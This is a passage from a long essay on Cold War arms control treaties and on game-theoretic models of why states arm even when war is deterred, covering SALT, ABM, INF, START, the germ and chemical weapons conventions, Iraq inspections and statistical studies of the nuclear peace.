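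MIRVs revived the fear of a disarming first strike. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that aims two warheads at every silo uses two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads on each missile, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, or roughly two for each of the 1,054 American silos. American analysts made this calculation in the late 1970s and warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the missiles in those silos with only 210 of its own 1,400 missiles. Politicians called the danger a "window of vulnerability". It helped to justify a new land-based missile, the MX, a more accurate submarine missile, and later President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme.

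Podvig's research suggests that the danger was exaggerated. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet tests showed that the real distance was 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a concrete silo. Podvig estimates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely achieved the ability to destroy silos, which American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. After a long internal dispute, Soviet leaders had also chosen MIRVs in hardened silos so that their missiles would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

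Even a perfect Soviet strike on the silos would have left the United States with its submarines, which carried 656 missiles, and some of its bombers. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Air Force itself thought in 1972 that fears for its silos were greatly exaggerated. The United States was sure it could retaliate, yet it still bought weapons to match an imagined Soviet advantage. Satellites could count silos but not measure how accurately a missile would land.

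SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, set equal totals for missiles and bombers, allowed each side no more than 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs, and barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile than it had already tested on that type. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, and they largely did until Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

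### A treaty for stability and for advantage

The ABM Treaty rested partly on an argument President Johnson had made in a letter to Kosygin, that missile defences would push both countries into building more missiles. A country might also fear that a rival with strong defences would strike first and rely on those defences to stop the few missiles that survived. After some hesitation, the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence.

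The Nixon administration was less united. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer argues that governments seek treaties for three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Gerard Smith, who led the arms control agency, wanted to ban missile defences because he thought they were destabilising. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard wanted to build them because they expected American electronics to produce a much better system than the Soviet one. They planned twelve sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, which survived only because the vice president broke the tie.

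Laird and Packard then began to favour strict limits because, if Congress would not pay for more than two American sites, a treaty could at least hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for four, they tried to change the American position to four American sites and one Soviet site, but Nixon decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. The Pentagon still won the right to continue research and to leave the treaty if America's "supreme interests" required it. Its officials hoped to resume building when the technology and the politics had improved, and the United States left the treaty thirty years later.

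This history makes it hard to call the ABM Treaty either simple proof of cooperation or pointless. The United States opened its one site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months, so Congress and the poor technology might have stopped the American programme without a treaty, but they could not have stopped the Soviet one. The treaty let Washington get something in return for restraint it would probably have practised anyway. American officials feared a large Soviet system, and the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow within the treaty's limit of 100, though nobody can say how many it would have built otherwise.

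### The end of "anytime, anywhere"

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile that could hit targets across Western Europe. In late 1983 the United States began sending its own intermediate-range missiles to Europe, some of which threatened Soviet leaders with very little warning. Both countries' missiles could make an attack in a crisis more tempting, though each country already had thousands of long-range warheads that could deter the other.

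These missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night and hide, so satellites could not verify a limit on them as they could a limit on missiles in silos. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they might have to let Soviet inspectors into places that built stealth aircraft and radar. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to inspect a cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA advised giving up inspections altogether.

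The solution was to inspect less. The treaty allowed visits to declared bases and permanent monitoring at the gate of one missile plant on each side. The Soviet plant was a particular problem because it made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage inside a closed canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without seeing how the SS-25 worked. Negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some violations, since they expected to detect any that mattered.

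The change in Moscow probably mattered more than the scanner, ingenious as it was. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and his advisers came to think that earlier fears about inspection were exaggerated. At a Politburo meeting about conventional forces in August 1986, General Sergei Akhromeyev warned that inspectors would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions and "see all that shame". The civilian leaders overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories when the Americans wanted only to wait outside. The Soviet government had changed its mind so completely that it might well have accepted a different inspection scheme.

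Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Banning the missiles outright also made compliance easier to check, because finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation. Under a ceiling of 200, an inspector who found one would have had to account for the others as well.

### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

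The conventions on biological and chemical weapons come close to a natural experiment, since both ban a whole class of weapons but only the chemical one provides for inspections. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before either convention existed. Deterrence seems to have influenced him, since his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a secure nuclear force can make another weapon look unnecessary.

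Soviet leaders drew the opposite conclusion. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began the largest germ weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Some Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too, and they had no way to check under the convention.

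Coe and Vaynman report that even after the discovery of this programme, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defence against germs. The trade-off between transparency and security is especially bad for biological weapons. A vaccine laboratory may hold the same organisms as a weapons laboratory, and an inspector who studies the vaccine work may learn what the country cannot yet defend itself against.

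American officials had a similar argument about chemical weapons in 1984. The defence secretary's office wanted inspectors to have free access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing inspections that the United States could not accept itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, requires members to declare their stocks and factories and to let an international agency inspect them. A member may demand an inspection of an undeclared site in another member country, but the inspected country can cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.

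Inspectors eventually confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. The system worked much less well against governments determined to deceive inspectors. Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again.

Inspections are only part of the reason the chemical treaty did better. An army needs thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, but it can grow a stock of germs from a small sample. The timing also differed. The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty in 1972, when its relations with the United States were improving but it was still building up its forces, while Russia signed the chemical one when it wanted Western help and could hardly afford its old stockpiles. Still, the Soviet germ programme shows how little a signature achieved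 when the other parties could not check compliance, and the threat of nuclear war did not limit the programme either.

### Two ways to cut arsenals in 1991

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. Unlike SALT I, it required real cuts and counted warheads as well as launchers. It also halved the Soviet force of very large missiles, which had frightened Americans in the 1970s, to 154 missiles with no more than 1,540 warheads.

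The treaty's headline figure of 6,000 warheads was misleading because a bomber carrying bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it carried more than a dozen. In 1990 outside analysts expected the combined US and Soviet total to fall from about 23,300 to 16,000, a cut of around a third instead of the advertised half. That would have left the United States with about as many strategic warheads as in 1973, and the Soviet Union with about as many as in 1980.

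Two months after signing START I, Bush chose a much quicker way to cut weapons than negotiating a treaty. Hard-line Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were scattered around a country that was breaking up. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By May 1992 the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia.

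The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to 13,700 in 1992, before START I entered into force. This is the best example in the nuclear age of tacit restraint reducing the number of weapons, which Schelling had thought tacit restraint could rarely do. Many of the cuts followed his rule about simple limits, since they eliminated several categories of weapon entirely. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Soviet army was leaving Central Europe, so American commanders had little use for nuclear shells that would have exploded in Germany, and both presidents worried more about stolen weapons than about each other.

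The cuts were fast, but neither side had the right to inspect anything, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Most outside estimates say Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, but foreign governments cannot check. Under START I, the two sides exchanged detailed lists of their forces and watched each other blow up silos and cut bombers into pieces, which took until 2001. The faster method may be better for weapons that a government no longer wants, but if it is giving up weapons it still values, its rival will want proof.

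### The dispute over credit

One view is that these treaties made deterrence safer and eventually reduced the arsenals it relied on. Jervis explains that as long as people thought preventing war meant being ready to win it, anything that helped the enemy's forces seemed harmful. The new aim of averting war, he writes, "opened a space for arms control". On this account, the cost of war helped make the treaties possible but did not replace them.

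Deterrence also made the treaties less dangerous to sign. A few hidden weapons, a major worry in 1946, would have made almost no difference by 1972, so governments could accept imperfect monitoring. But this reassurance depended on keeping large forces.

Critics reply that the treaties mostly recorded what governments had already decided, or resulted from better relations. The first criticism fits SALT I fairly well, since its ceilings did not require the United States to give up anything and let the Soviet Union finish what it was building. The second criticism fits the later treaties. Jervis thought in 1991 that they had succeeded less because of clever ideas or technology than because the Soviet Union had been transformed. Obstacles that had seemed enormous under earlier leaders disappeared under Gorbachev.

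But better relations cannot explain the whole record. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, notes that SALT began during the Vietnam War, while both sides were building up their forces. The United States and China have agreed on almost nothing about nuclear weapons, even though their relations were often calmer. Bonin argues that the military balance matters, along with the intensity of the rivalry and whether the two sides think alike about what nuclear weapons are for. This helps explain why two enemies that could both retaliate might still fail to reach an agreement.

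The best test of a treaty is whether a government stopped building weapons at a point where it would otherwise have continued. SALT II, though never ratified, provides a good test. Podvig's data show 818 land-based Soviet missiles with MIRVs, counted by the treaty's rules, in each year from 1984 to 1986. That was two below the limit of 820, and the number then fell. Some American projections in the 1970s had expected as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the actual figure. Those projections may have been wrong, and Soviet negotiators may have insisted on 820 because they had never planned to build more. But the force stayed just below the limit for three years, which suggests that the treaty restrained it. Deterrence alone had not made the Soviet Union stop, although by then it had had enough warheads to deter an American attack for well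 over a decade.

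## Why states arm even when war is deterred: models from 1993 to 2020

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they kept building weapons long after they had enough to deter an attack. Rivalry between the armed services and bad intelligence explain part of this, but two governments with neither problem might not have stopped much sooner. If each knew exactly how strong the other was, and neither wanted a war that would leave it worse off, would they still buy more weapons than they needed to keep the peace?

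Older theories of war do little to explain why states arm. Most take each country's military power as given and cover only whether it will fight, as Jackson and Morelli observe in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007). From the early 1990s, political scientists and economists built mathematical models in which states choose both how much to arm and whether to attack.

### Paying for peace every year

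*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their income between their armies and things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack each other. Powell found conditions under which neither ever attacks, so states with no government above them can live in peace, but they have to keep spending on their armies to do so.

Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year and must spend 30 of it on its army, for ever, to deter its neighbour. Peace is worth 70 a year. If the country attacks, it has an even chance of winning, and victory would bring in another 50 a year from the neighbour's land and remove the need for an army. War is therefore worth half of 150, or 75 a year, so the country attacks even though its army was deterring the neighbour. If deterrence cost only 10 a year, peace would be worth 90 and the country would not attack.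 A more destructive war would also prevent the attack. If the damage took 20 a year off the winner's income, attacking would be worth only 65, less than the 70 from peace.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe note in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that Immanuel Kant had described by 1795 how states may go to war to escape the cost of staying armed. This is a poor reason for nuclear powers to fight, because no saving on defence could make up for losing every large city, but deterring war in this way does not reduce their defence budgets.

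### When equal armies do not last

In Powell's model, states take turns, so each sees the other's army and can respond to it. In Jackson and Morelli's model, both states choose their armies at the same time, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to fight. With this small change in timing, the outcome depends heavily on the cost of war.

If war costs very little, the two states attack each other even when they are evenly matched, because a war now saves them years of military spending. If war is overwhelmingly costly, neither ever attacks. At costs between these extremes, no peace is permanent. When both states keep armies of the same size, either can save money by dismissing a few soldiers, because the other won't accept the cost of a war for a slightly better chance of victory. Once both armies are small enough, one state gains by building a large army and conquering its neighbour.

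A state facing a large army does best with a medium one, just big enough to make an attack unprofitable. Against a medium army, which can't attack profitably, a small army is enough, but the best response to a small army is a large one. As in rock-paper-scissors, a rival can exploit a state that always makes the same choice. Jackson and Morelli call states with large, medium and small armies hawks, deterrents and doves, and prove that whenever the cost of war is in the middle range, states must sometimes choose each of the three. Peace can last a very long time, but it eventually ends when a hawk meets a dove. The result can also describe a world of many countries, some heavily armed and some lightly, whose governments don't know which of the others they will quarrel with.

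The strong claim applies most clearly when war is overwhelmingly costly. In the basic model, an army is useful only for fighting or for preventing an attack, so a state that expects no war has no reason to pay for an army. But the superpowers expected no gain from war and still paid for enormous forces, so the model leaves out something important.

Jackson and Morelli model two states that have a chance to reach a binding settlement after they arm. In the model, a better chance of settlement makes peace more likely overall, but it also widens the gap between the strongest and weakest armies. It can leave both countries poorer, because they arm to strengthen their bargaining positions. Data on wars and armies from 1816 to 2000 match the predictions about peace and unequal arming, but this is only weak support because so much else changed over that period. The idea that states arm in order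 to negotiate is useful even without that evidence.

### Weapons that pile up

Both of these models assume that states must buy their military strength afresh each year. This suits a decision about how many soldiers to employ better than a missile race, because soldiers must be paid every year, while a missile built this year will still be there next year. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) instead lets weapons accumulate. Each state can add one unit a year, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has a large enough advantage.

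Two similar states then build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Suppose an attacker needs three times as many units as the defender to win. When each side has one unit, adding a second would give a state only a two-to-one advantage, so both stop there. If an advantage of 1.5 to 1 is enough, each side has to reach three units, because four against three falls short of that ratio.

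| Advantage an attacker needs | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |
| Equal numbers are enough | Never stops |

In the last row, the states race forever and never fight, which seems similar to the Cold War. The table also supports Schelling's warning that a treaty could set its limit on arms too low for safety. However, if the build-up looks too expensive, the states may prefer to fight at the start, with an even chance of winning.

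Fearon also studied a version in which more weapons gradually improve the odds of winning instead of guaranteeing victory. In that version, states stop arming at a higher level if they want territory more, war is less costly, attackers have an advantage, or each side is slow to notice what the other is building. The cost of war limits arming here, and the states stop at the lowest safe level without a treaty. A treaty could help mainly by letting each side detect a breakout sooner. This is probably the best theoretical support for relying on the cost of war, though it depends on weapons being useful only for conquest and defence.

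Rivals with unequal aims are less predictable. If one state wants only to be safe and the other would like to conquer it, the peaceful state wants to build weapons in case the greedy one does, while the greedy one doesn't want to waste money on an army it can't use. Each therefore has a reason to make its choice hard to predict, and the peaceful state tends to have more weapons. War happens only if the greedy state builds while the peaceful one doesn't, which Fearon thought fairly unlikely.

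### The war constraint

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models a second use for weapons, as bargaining leverage in disputes well short of conquest, such as those over trade rules, fishing grounds or influence in a third country.

Each year the two states decide how much of their income to spend on arms. If neither attacks, they divide the disputed issues according to their relative strength. If one attacks, the winner takes all the issues and the loser's territory, and no longer needs an army. Peace lasts only if each state prefers its share of the issues, minus its spending on arms, to its best surprise attack, which is to spend its whole income on weapons for one year and attack before the other responds. The war constraint is the lowest level of arms at which neither state would gain from such an attack.

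In this example, each state has an income of 1 a year, the disputed issues are worth 0.4 a year, and the rival's territory is worth 0.5. Defenders have an advantage, so an attacker that spends its whole income on arms has a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + *a*) of beating a defender that spends *a*, which is one in three if they are equally armed. Both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, so the expense of a one-year breakout is negligible. The loser of a war gets nothing, and the winner pays the cost of war out of its income in every later year, as Bressler and colleagues assume, following Fearon.

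If that cost is 0.6, victory is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.3 a year. Peace without arms is worth 1.2, the state's income plus half the issues. An attack on an unarmed neighbour would be certain to succeed, so each state would attack, and both therefore need some arms.

If arms were free, about 0.04 would be enough to deter an attack, because they reduce its value to 1.2. But the states have to pay for those arms, which reduces the value of peace to about 1.16 and makes attack tempting again. They therefore need more arms, which lower the value of peace further, until at about 0.08 peace and breakout are both worth 1.12. Fearon calls attention to this feedback loop, in which arming to deter an attack makes a state less content with the peace it is protecting. Here it doubles the arms the two states need.

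At a war cost of 0.7, victory is worth 1.2, which is no better than unarmed peace, so the states need no arms to keep the peace. At a war cost of 0.5, they need an arms level of 0.20. Below a war cost of about 0.46, no level of arms can keep the peace, because extra weapons reduce the value of peace faster than they reduce the value of attack.

Now suppose the states also compete for leverage. If each spends 0.05 on arms, each gets half of the disputed issues, worth 0.20. If one state spent another 0.02, its share would be worth about 0.23, so it would gain more than it spent. The other state has the same incentive, so both keep arming until each spends 0.10. At that point, another 0.02 of arms would win less than 0.02 worth of issues. In general, each state spends a quarter of what the disputed issues are worth, whatever a war would cost.

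| Cost of war | Arms needed to keep the peace | Arms if the states compete for leverage | What a deal would save each state per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No level is enough | Peace fails | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Nothing |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When war costs 0.5, the states must arm to 0.20 to deter each other, so a deal to cut arms would lead to war. As war becomes costlier, the arms needed for peace fall to zero, much as believers in the strong claim would expect. But each state still spends 0.10 competing for leverage, and they divide the issues equally, as they would if neither had spent anything. They therefore waste more as war becomes costlier, and could gain more from an agreement.

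Reaching the lower level takes cooperation, which may be formal or tacit. If war costs 0.7 and both states disarm, each gets 1.2 a year instead of 1.1. But if one keeps a token force, it wins every dispute and gets 1.4. If the other responds by going back to competition for good, the cheat gains 0.2 this year and loses 0.1 in every later year. Cheating brings no net gain as long as each state gives next year at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this year.

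States could most easily reach a tacit deal at zero arms, which fits Schelling's rule about simple limits. They would not arrive at a level like 0.08 without discussion. When the war constraint allows some cuts but not complete disarmament, the states probably have to negotiate specific numbers and write them down.

The states in Fearon's model know everything about each other, so neither mistakes nor mistrust explains why they overspend on arms. In the usual explanation of arms races, by contrast, each state wants only to keep what it has but arms because it fears that the other secretly wants more.

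### Two objections

The first weak point is the rule for dividing the issues. Fearon assumes that more arms bring better terms, so his states naturally buy arms to get them. As in the province example, a costly enough war removes that reward if the present division can change only through a credible threat of war. In an intermediate case, where military strength affected only half of the disputed issues in the example, competition would push spending to 0.05 instead of 0.10.

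The Cold War evidence that military superiority brings bargaining leverage is mixed. Neither Khrushchev's boasts over Berlin nor the American lead in warheads during the Cuban missile crisis clearly brought better terms. Yet governments that doubted the value of superiority still feared that the other side believed in it. That fear is enough to keep an arms competition going, even if superiority provides little real leverage.

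The other difficulty is that the example treats the cost of war as fixed, so a high cost allows both states to disarm completely. In the nuclear age, most of that cost comes from the weapons themselves. If the United States and the Soviet Union had given up every warhead, war between them would have become much less destructive, and the first to rebuild a few bombs would have had an enormous advantage. The war constraint for nuclear rivals is therefore something like a secure second-strike force, rather than zero. That leaves plenty of room for cuts from 60,000 warheads, but much less from a few hundred.

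### Railways, nuclear weapons and the advantage of attacking

Fearon uses the war constraint to explain why states arm more heavily in some periods than in others. Railways let a state gather a very large army and move it to the border within weeks, so a neighbour with a small peacetime force could no longer count on having time to respond. This tightened the constraint, and the great powers of the late nineteenth century kept bigger armies. Nuclear weapons loosened it by making it ruinous to try to conquer a country that had them.

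The account of railways fits the years before 1914 well, when the Russian lines towards Germany alarmed Berlin almost as much as the Russian army did. The account of nuclear weapons is harder to judge. The United States spent roughly a tenth of its national income on defence through much of the 1950s, far more than in any earlier period of peace. Competition for leverage could explain that, but so could the American plan to destroy Soviet weapons before they were launched. In the theory, a costly war permits low spending but competition may keep spending high, so almost any defence budget is compatible with it. Testing it would require a separate measure of how much leverage governments expected their weapons to bring.

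Railways and nuclear weapons also affect how easily an attacker can win. In the example, suppose war costs 0.6 and an attacker has a one-in-three chance of beating an equally armed defender when both have spent everything on arms. If a new technology raises that chance to about 38%, the arms needed to keep the peace rise from 0.08 to 0.13. At 41%, no level of arms can keep the peace. If war costs 0.7 or more, however, the same change makes no difference, because even certain victory would not be worth the war.

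Bressler and colleagues extended Fearon's model to see what happens after peace fails. In the extended model, states' welfare is U-shaped as attacking gets easier. It is highest when defenders have a strong advantage, since a small army then deters everyone, and it falls as peace requires more arms. Once war is unavoidable, a further advantage for attackers makes states better off again. Most scholars, by contrast, think that states are worse off the easier it is to attack.

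This recovery has two causes. First, extra weapons improve a state's chances most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. If attackers nearly always win, a slightly bigger army matters much less than striking first, so states spend less on arms. Second, wars are shorter because the first campaign usually decides them instead of ending in stalemate. After that, one state rules everything and no one needs to arm.

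Their historical cases are mainly about unification. For more than a century before 1600, Japan's warlords could rarely conquer and hold large territories, and the country stayed in civil war. Then three successive leaders reorganised their armies, adopted new weapons and united it, and more than two and a half centuries of peace followed. In China, about 250 years of war between rival states ended in 221 BC, when the ruler of Qin completed a nine-year conquest with the help of better siege equipment.

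Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution, because governments have often expected a quick victory and got a long war. Their examples include Japan's invasions of Korea in 1592 and China in 1937, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. They also think peaceful federation is better than conquest.

A more basic problem is that their measure of welfare adds up what states can expect to receive, including a state that loses and disappears, but doesn't count the people who die or have to live under the conqueror. The recovery also depends on decisive wars doing relatively little damage. A nuclear first strike might decide a war within hours and still kill tens of millions, so the recovery is a weak reason to welcome weapons that favour the attacker.

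### Cheating and inspection

In these models an agreement to limit arms works if each side can see when the other breaks it. Coe and Vaynman study what happens when that is difficult. They estimate that arming cost the world $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals could forgo their armies, settle their disputes on the terms those armies would have won them, and share the savings. Arming is therefore puzzling for the same reason as war, but states arm all the time and fight only occasionally.

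Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation for why states arm, because it does not explain why they so often refuse inspections. Weapons, unlike a government's intentions, can be inspected, so a state that wants others to believe it is keeping an agreement can let them in to look.

In one model, a state can arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can offer better terms in their disputes in return for restraint. It can also respond to arming, or the prospect of it, with sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or its own arms build-up. A secret programme costs money and may fail, and the watching state may notice it.

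Suppose a programme costs 0.5 a month and has a 10% chance of succeeding in any month. Compared with having no deal, success would leave the cheating state 40 better off, while keeping the deal leaves it 10 better off. A month of cheating therefore brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 40 − 0.5 = 3.5, but the state loses the deal, worth 10, if the programme succeeds or the other side discovers it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the monthly chance of success or discovery reaches 35%. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so the other side must catch about 28% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

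The faster a state could arm, the more closely others must watch it. If a state's arms programme had only a 5% chance of succeeding each month, an 11% chance of detection would be enough. Coe and Vaynman apply this to nuclear technology, where a country with advanced laboratories needs closer monitoring than one without.

The more destructive a war or an arms race would be, the more both sides gain by avoiding it, and the more there is to offer a state that keeps its word. If the deal in the example were worth 20 instead of 10, the watching state would need to catch only about 8% of attempts. A high cost of war can therefore make an imperfectly monitored agreement good enough, as it did for SALT I, but the states still have to reach an agreement.

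Coe and Vaynman call an agreement closed if each side relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning its own satellites, spies and other sources. Closed agreements suit warships much better than cyber weapons, which are easier to hide and harder to tell apart from civilian technology. Where unilateral monitoring is too weak, the states need an open agreement, in which they admit inspectors or hand over information.

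An open deal has to meet two conditions that may conflict. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it has learned, than keep the agreement. Suppose satellites would catch 10% of attempts to cheat, visits to declared sites 20%, and visits anywhere 40%. Only visits anywhere would reach the 28% needed in the example. But if those visits would also show where the inspected state's leaders sleep and where its air defences are weak, that state will refuse them, and the two sides will have no deal even though both would have preferred one.

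The severity of this transparency-security trade-off depends on what else an inspector would see. Inspectors can more easily check that a country is not making bomb material, which takes a few large plants, than that it is not turning the material into bombs, which it could do quietly at many military bases. Inspections are also safer for a country where civilian companies run the plants and newspapers already report on most things than for a secretive one where the army runs them.

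Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections could be as thorough as necessary, and if one side broke the agreement, the other would be no worse off than if they had never signed it. On this view, the inspected state's mistrust matters as much as the inspecting state's, because the inspecting state cannot commit to not using what it learns, which is another commitment problem.

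### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes were still running. Coe and Vaynman ask why Iraq and the United States could not agree on a way to prove that the programmes had stopped.

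Satellites and spies could not have provided the proof. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned the extent of both only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country after a family quarrel. Iraq still had the scientists to start again. American intelligence reported in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was pursuing such weapons. It had little direct evidence, which was unsurprising given Iraq's record of concealment.

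Thorough inspections could have settled whether Iraq had the weapons. An American-led team searched the country after the invasion and established that it did not. But in the 1990s the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

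In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits they obstructed were to palaces and security offices. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself.

The recordings and Iraq's choice of which sites to obstruct are good evidence that Saddam feared inspections for this reason. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off, which is less certain. In November 2002 inspectors returned to Iraq with much wider access, including to the palaces, and had found no active weapons programme when the United States invaded four months later. By then some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. A government that wants to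 overthrow another may not offer a deal even when it can check compliance.

The expected cost of war did not prevent this war either. Saddam had far more to lose than the United States, but he thought the inspections that might have prevented an invasion could also remove him from power. American leaders expected a short and fairly cheap campaign, and were wrong about what would follow it.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries they examined, between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes their cases important, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, because in several of the negotiations between these rivals the two sides also disagreed about the ratio of forces.

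### What the models leave out

In these models, each state is a single decision-maker with one goal. Real governments contain armed services that compete for weapons, as the American services did over the nuclear stockpile, and politicians who want factories in their districts. Calculations about conquest or leverage do not account for these domestic interests.

Most of the models also have only two states. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not let countries ally against a strong power or join it. Adding a third state can change the result. In Fearon's 2011 model, two states stop at one unit each if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. With three states, the other two could each add a unit and attack together, with four units against one. The states are safe only at three units each, when such an attack would bring eight units against three. If an attacker needs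 only a two-to-one advantage, no equal level is safe, because two states that each have slightly more weapons than the third always have more than twice as many together. A limit that works for two rivals may therefore not work for three, although allies rarely cooperate so neatly and alliances also protect weak states.

War in these models also usually ends with one side winning and the other disappearing. The models leave out border clashes, proxy wars and crises in which both sides deliberately run a risk, although nuclear powers have most often tried to use their strength in those situations. The models' only substitute for them is the assumption that arms bring better terms.

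States in these models make almost no errors about what their rivals are doing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can fail to notice cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating. American intelligence made that mistake over Iraq, and a similar one over the missile gap. False alarms would make agreements more fragile, because a state that kept its word could still lose the benefits. They would also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to hold back if its rival may punish it anyway.

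The models also leave out accidental war, which nearly happened during the Cuban missile crisis. If the risk of accidental war were even 1% a year, the risk over forty years would be about one in three. Larger forces on higher alert might increase that risk while making a deliberate attack less attractive, so a level of arms that satisfies the war constraint could still be too dangerous to keep for long.

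## Counting wars, arms races and treaties

Formal models can show that an arms race might continue even when war is too costly to fight, but not how often this happens. To find out, political scientists have searched two centuries of wars, disputes and military budgets for patterns. They usually treat each pair of states in each year as a separate observation, so India and Pakistan count as one case in 1999 and another in 2000. Most use the Correlates of War data, in which fighting between states counts as a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle.

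### Nuclear weapons and war between their owners

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, controlling for factors such as distance, alliances and trade. War was more likely when only one state had them, but much less likely when both did. Rauchhaus also thought the results supported the stability-instability paradox, because nuclear weapons seemed to prevent large wars while still allowing smaller clashes.

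Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalyzed the data and code from an earlier study. Its results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausibly large effect that Bell and Miller attributed to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons. Pairs of nuclear states also did not clash more often at low levels, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the two had clashed before they got nuclear weapons.

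Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. In a standard regression, the best-fitting effect is then infinitely large, and the software outputs whatever number it has reached when it stops. Researchers can get a sensible estimate only by assuming something about how large the effect could plausibly be. The political scientist Carlisle Rainey later used this dispute to illustrate how much the conclusion can depend on that assumption.

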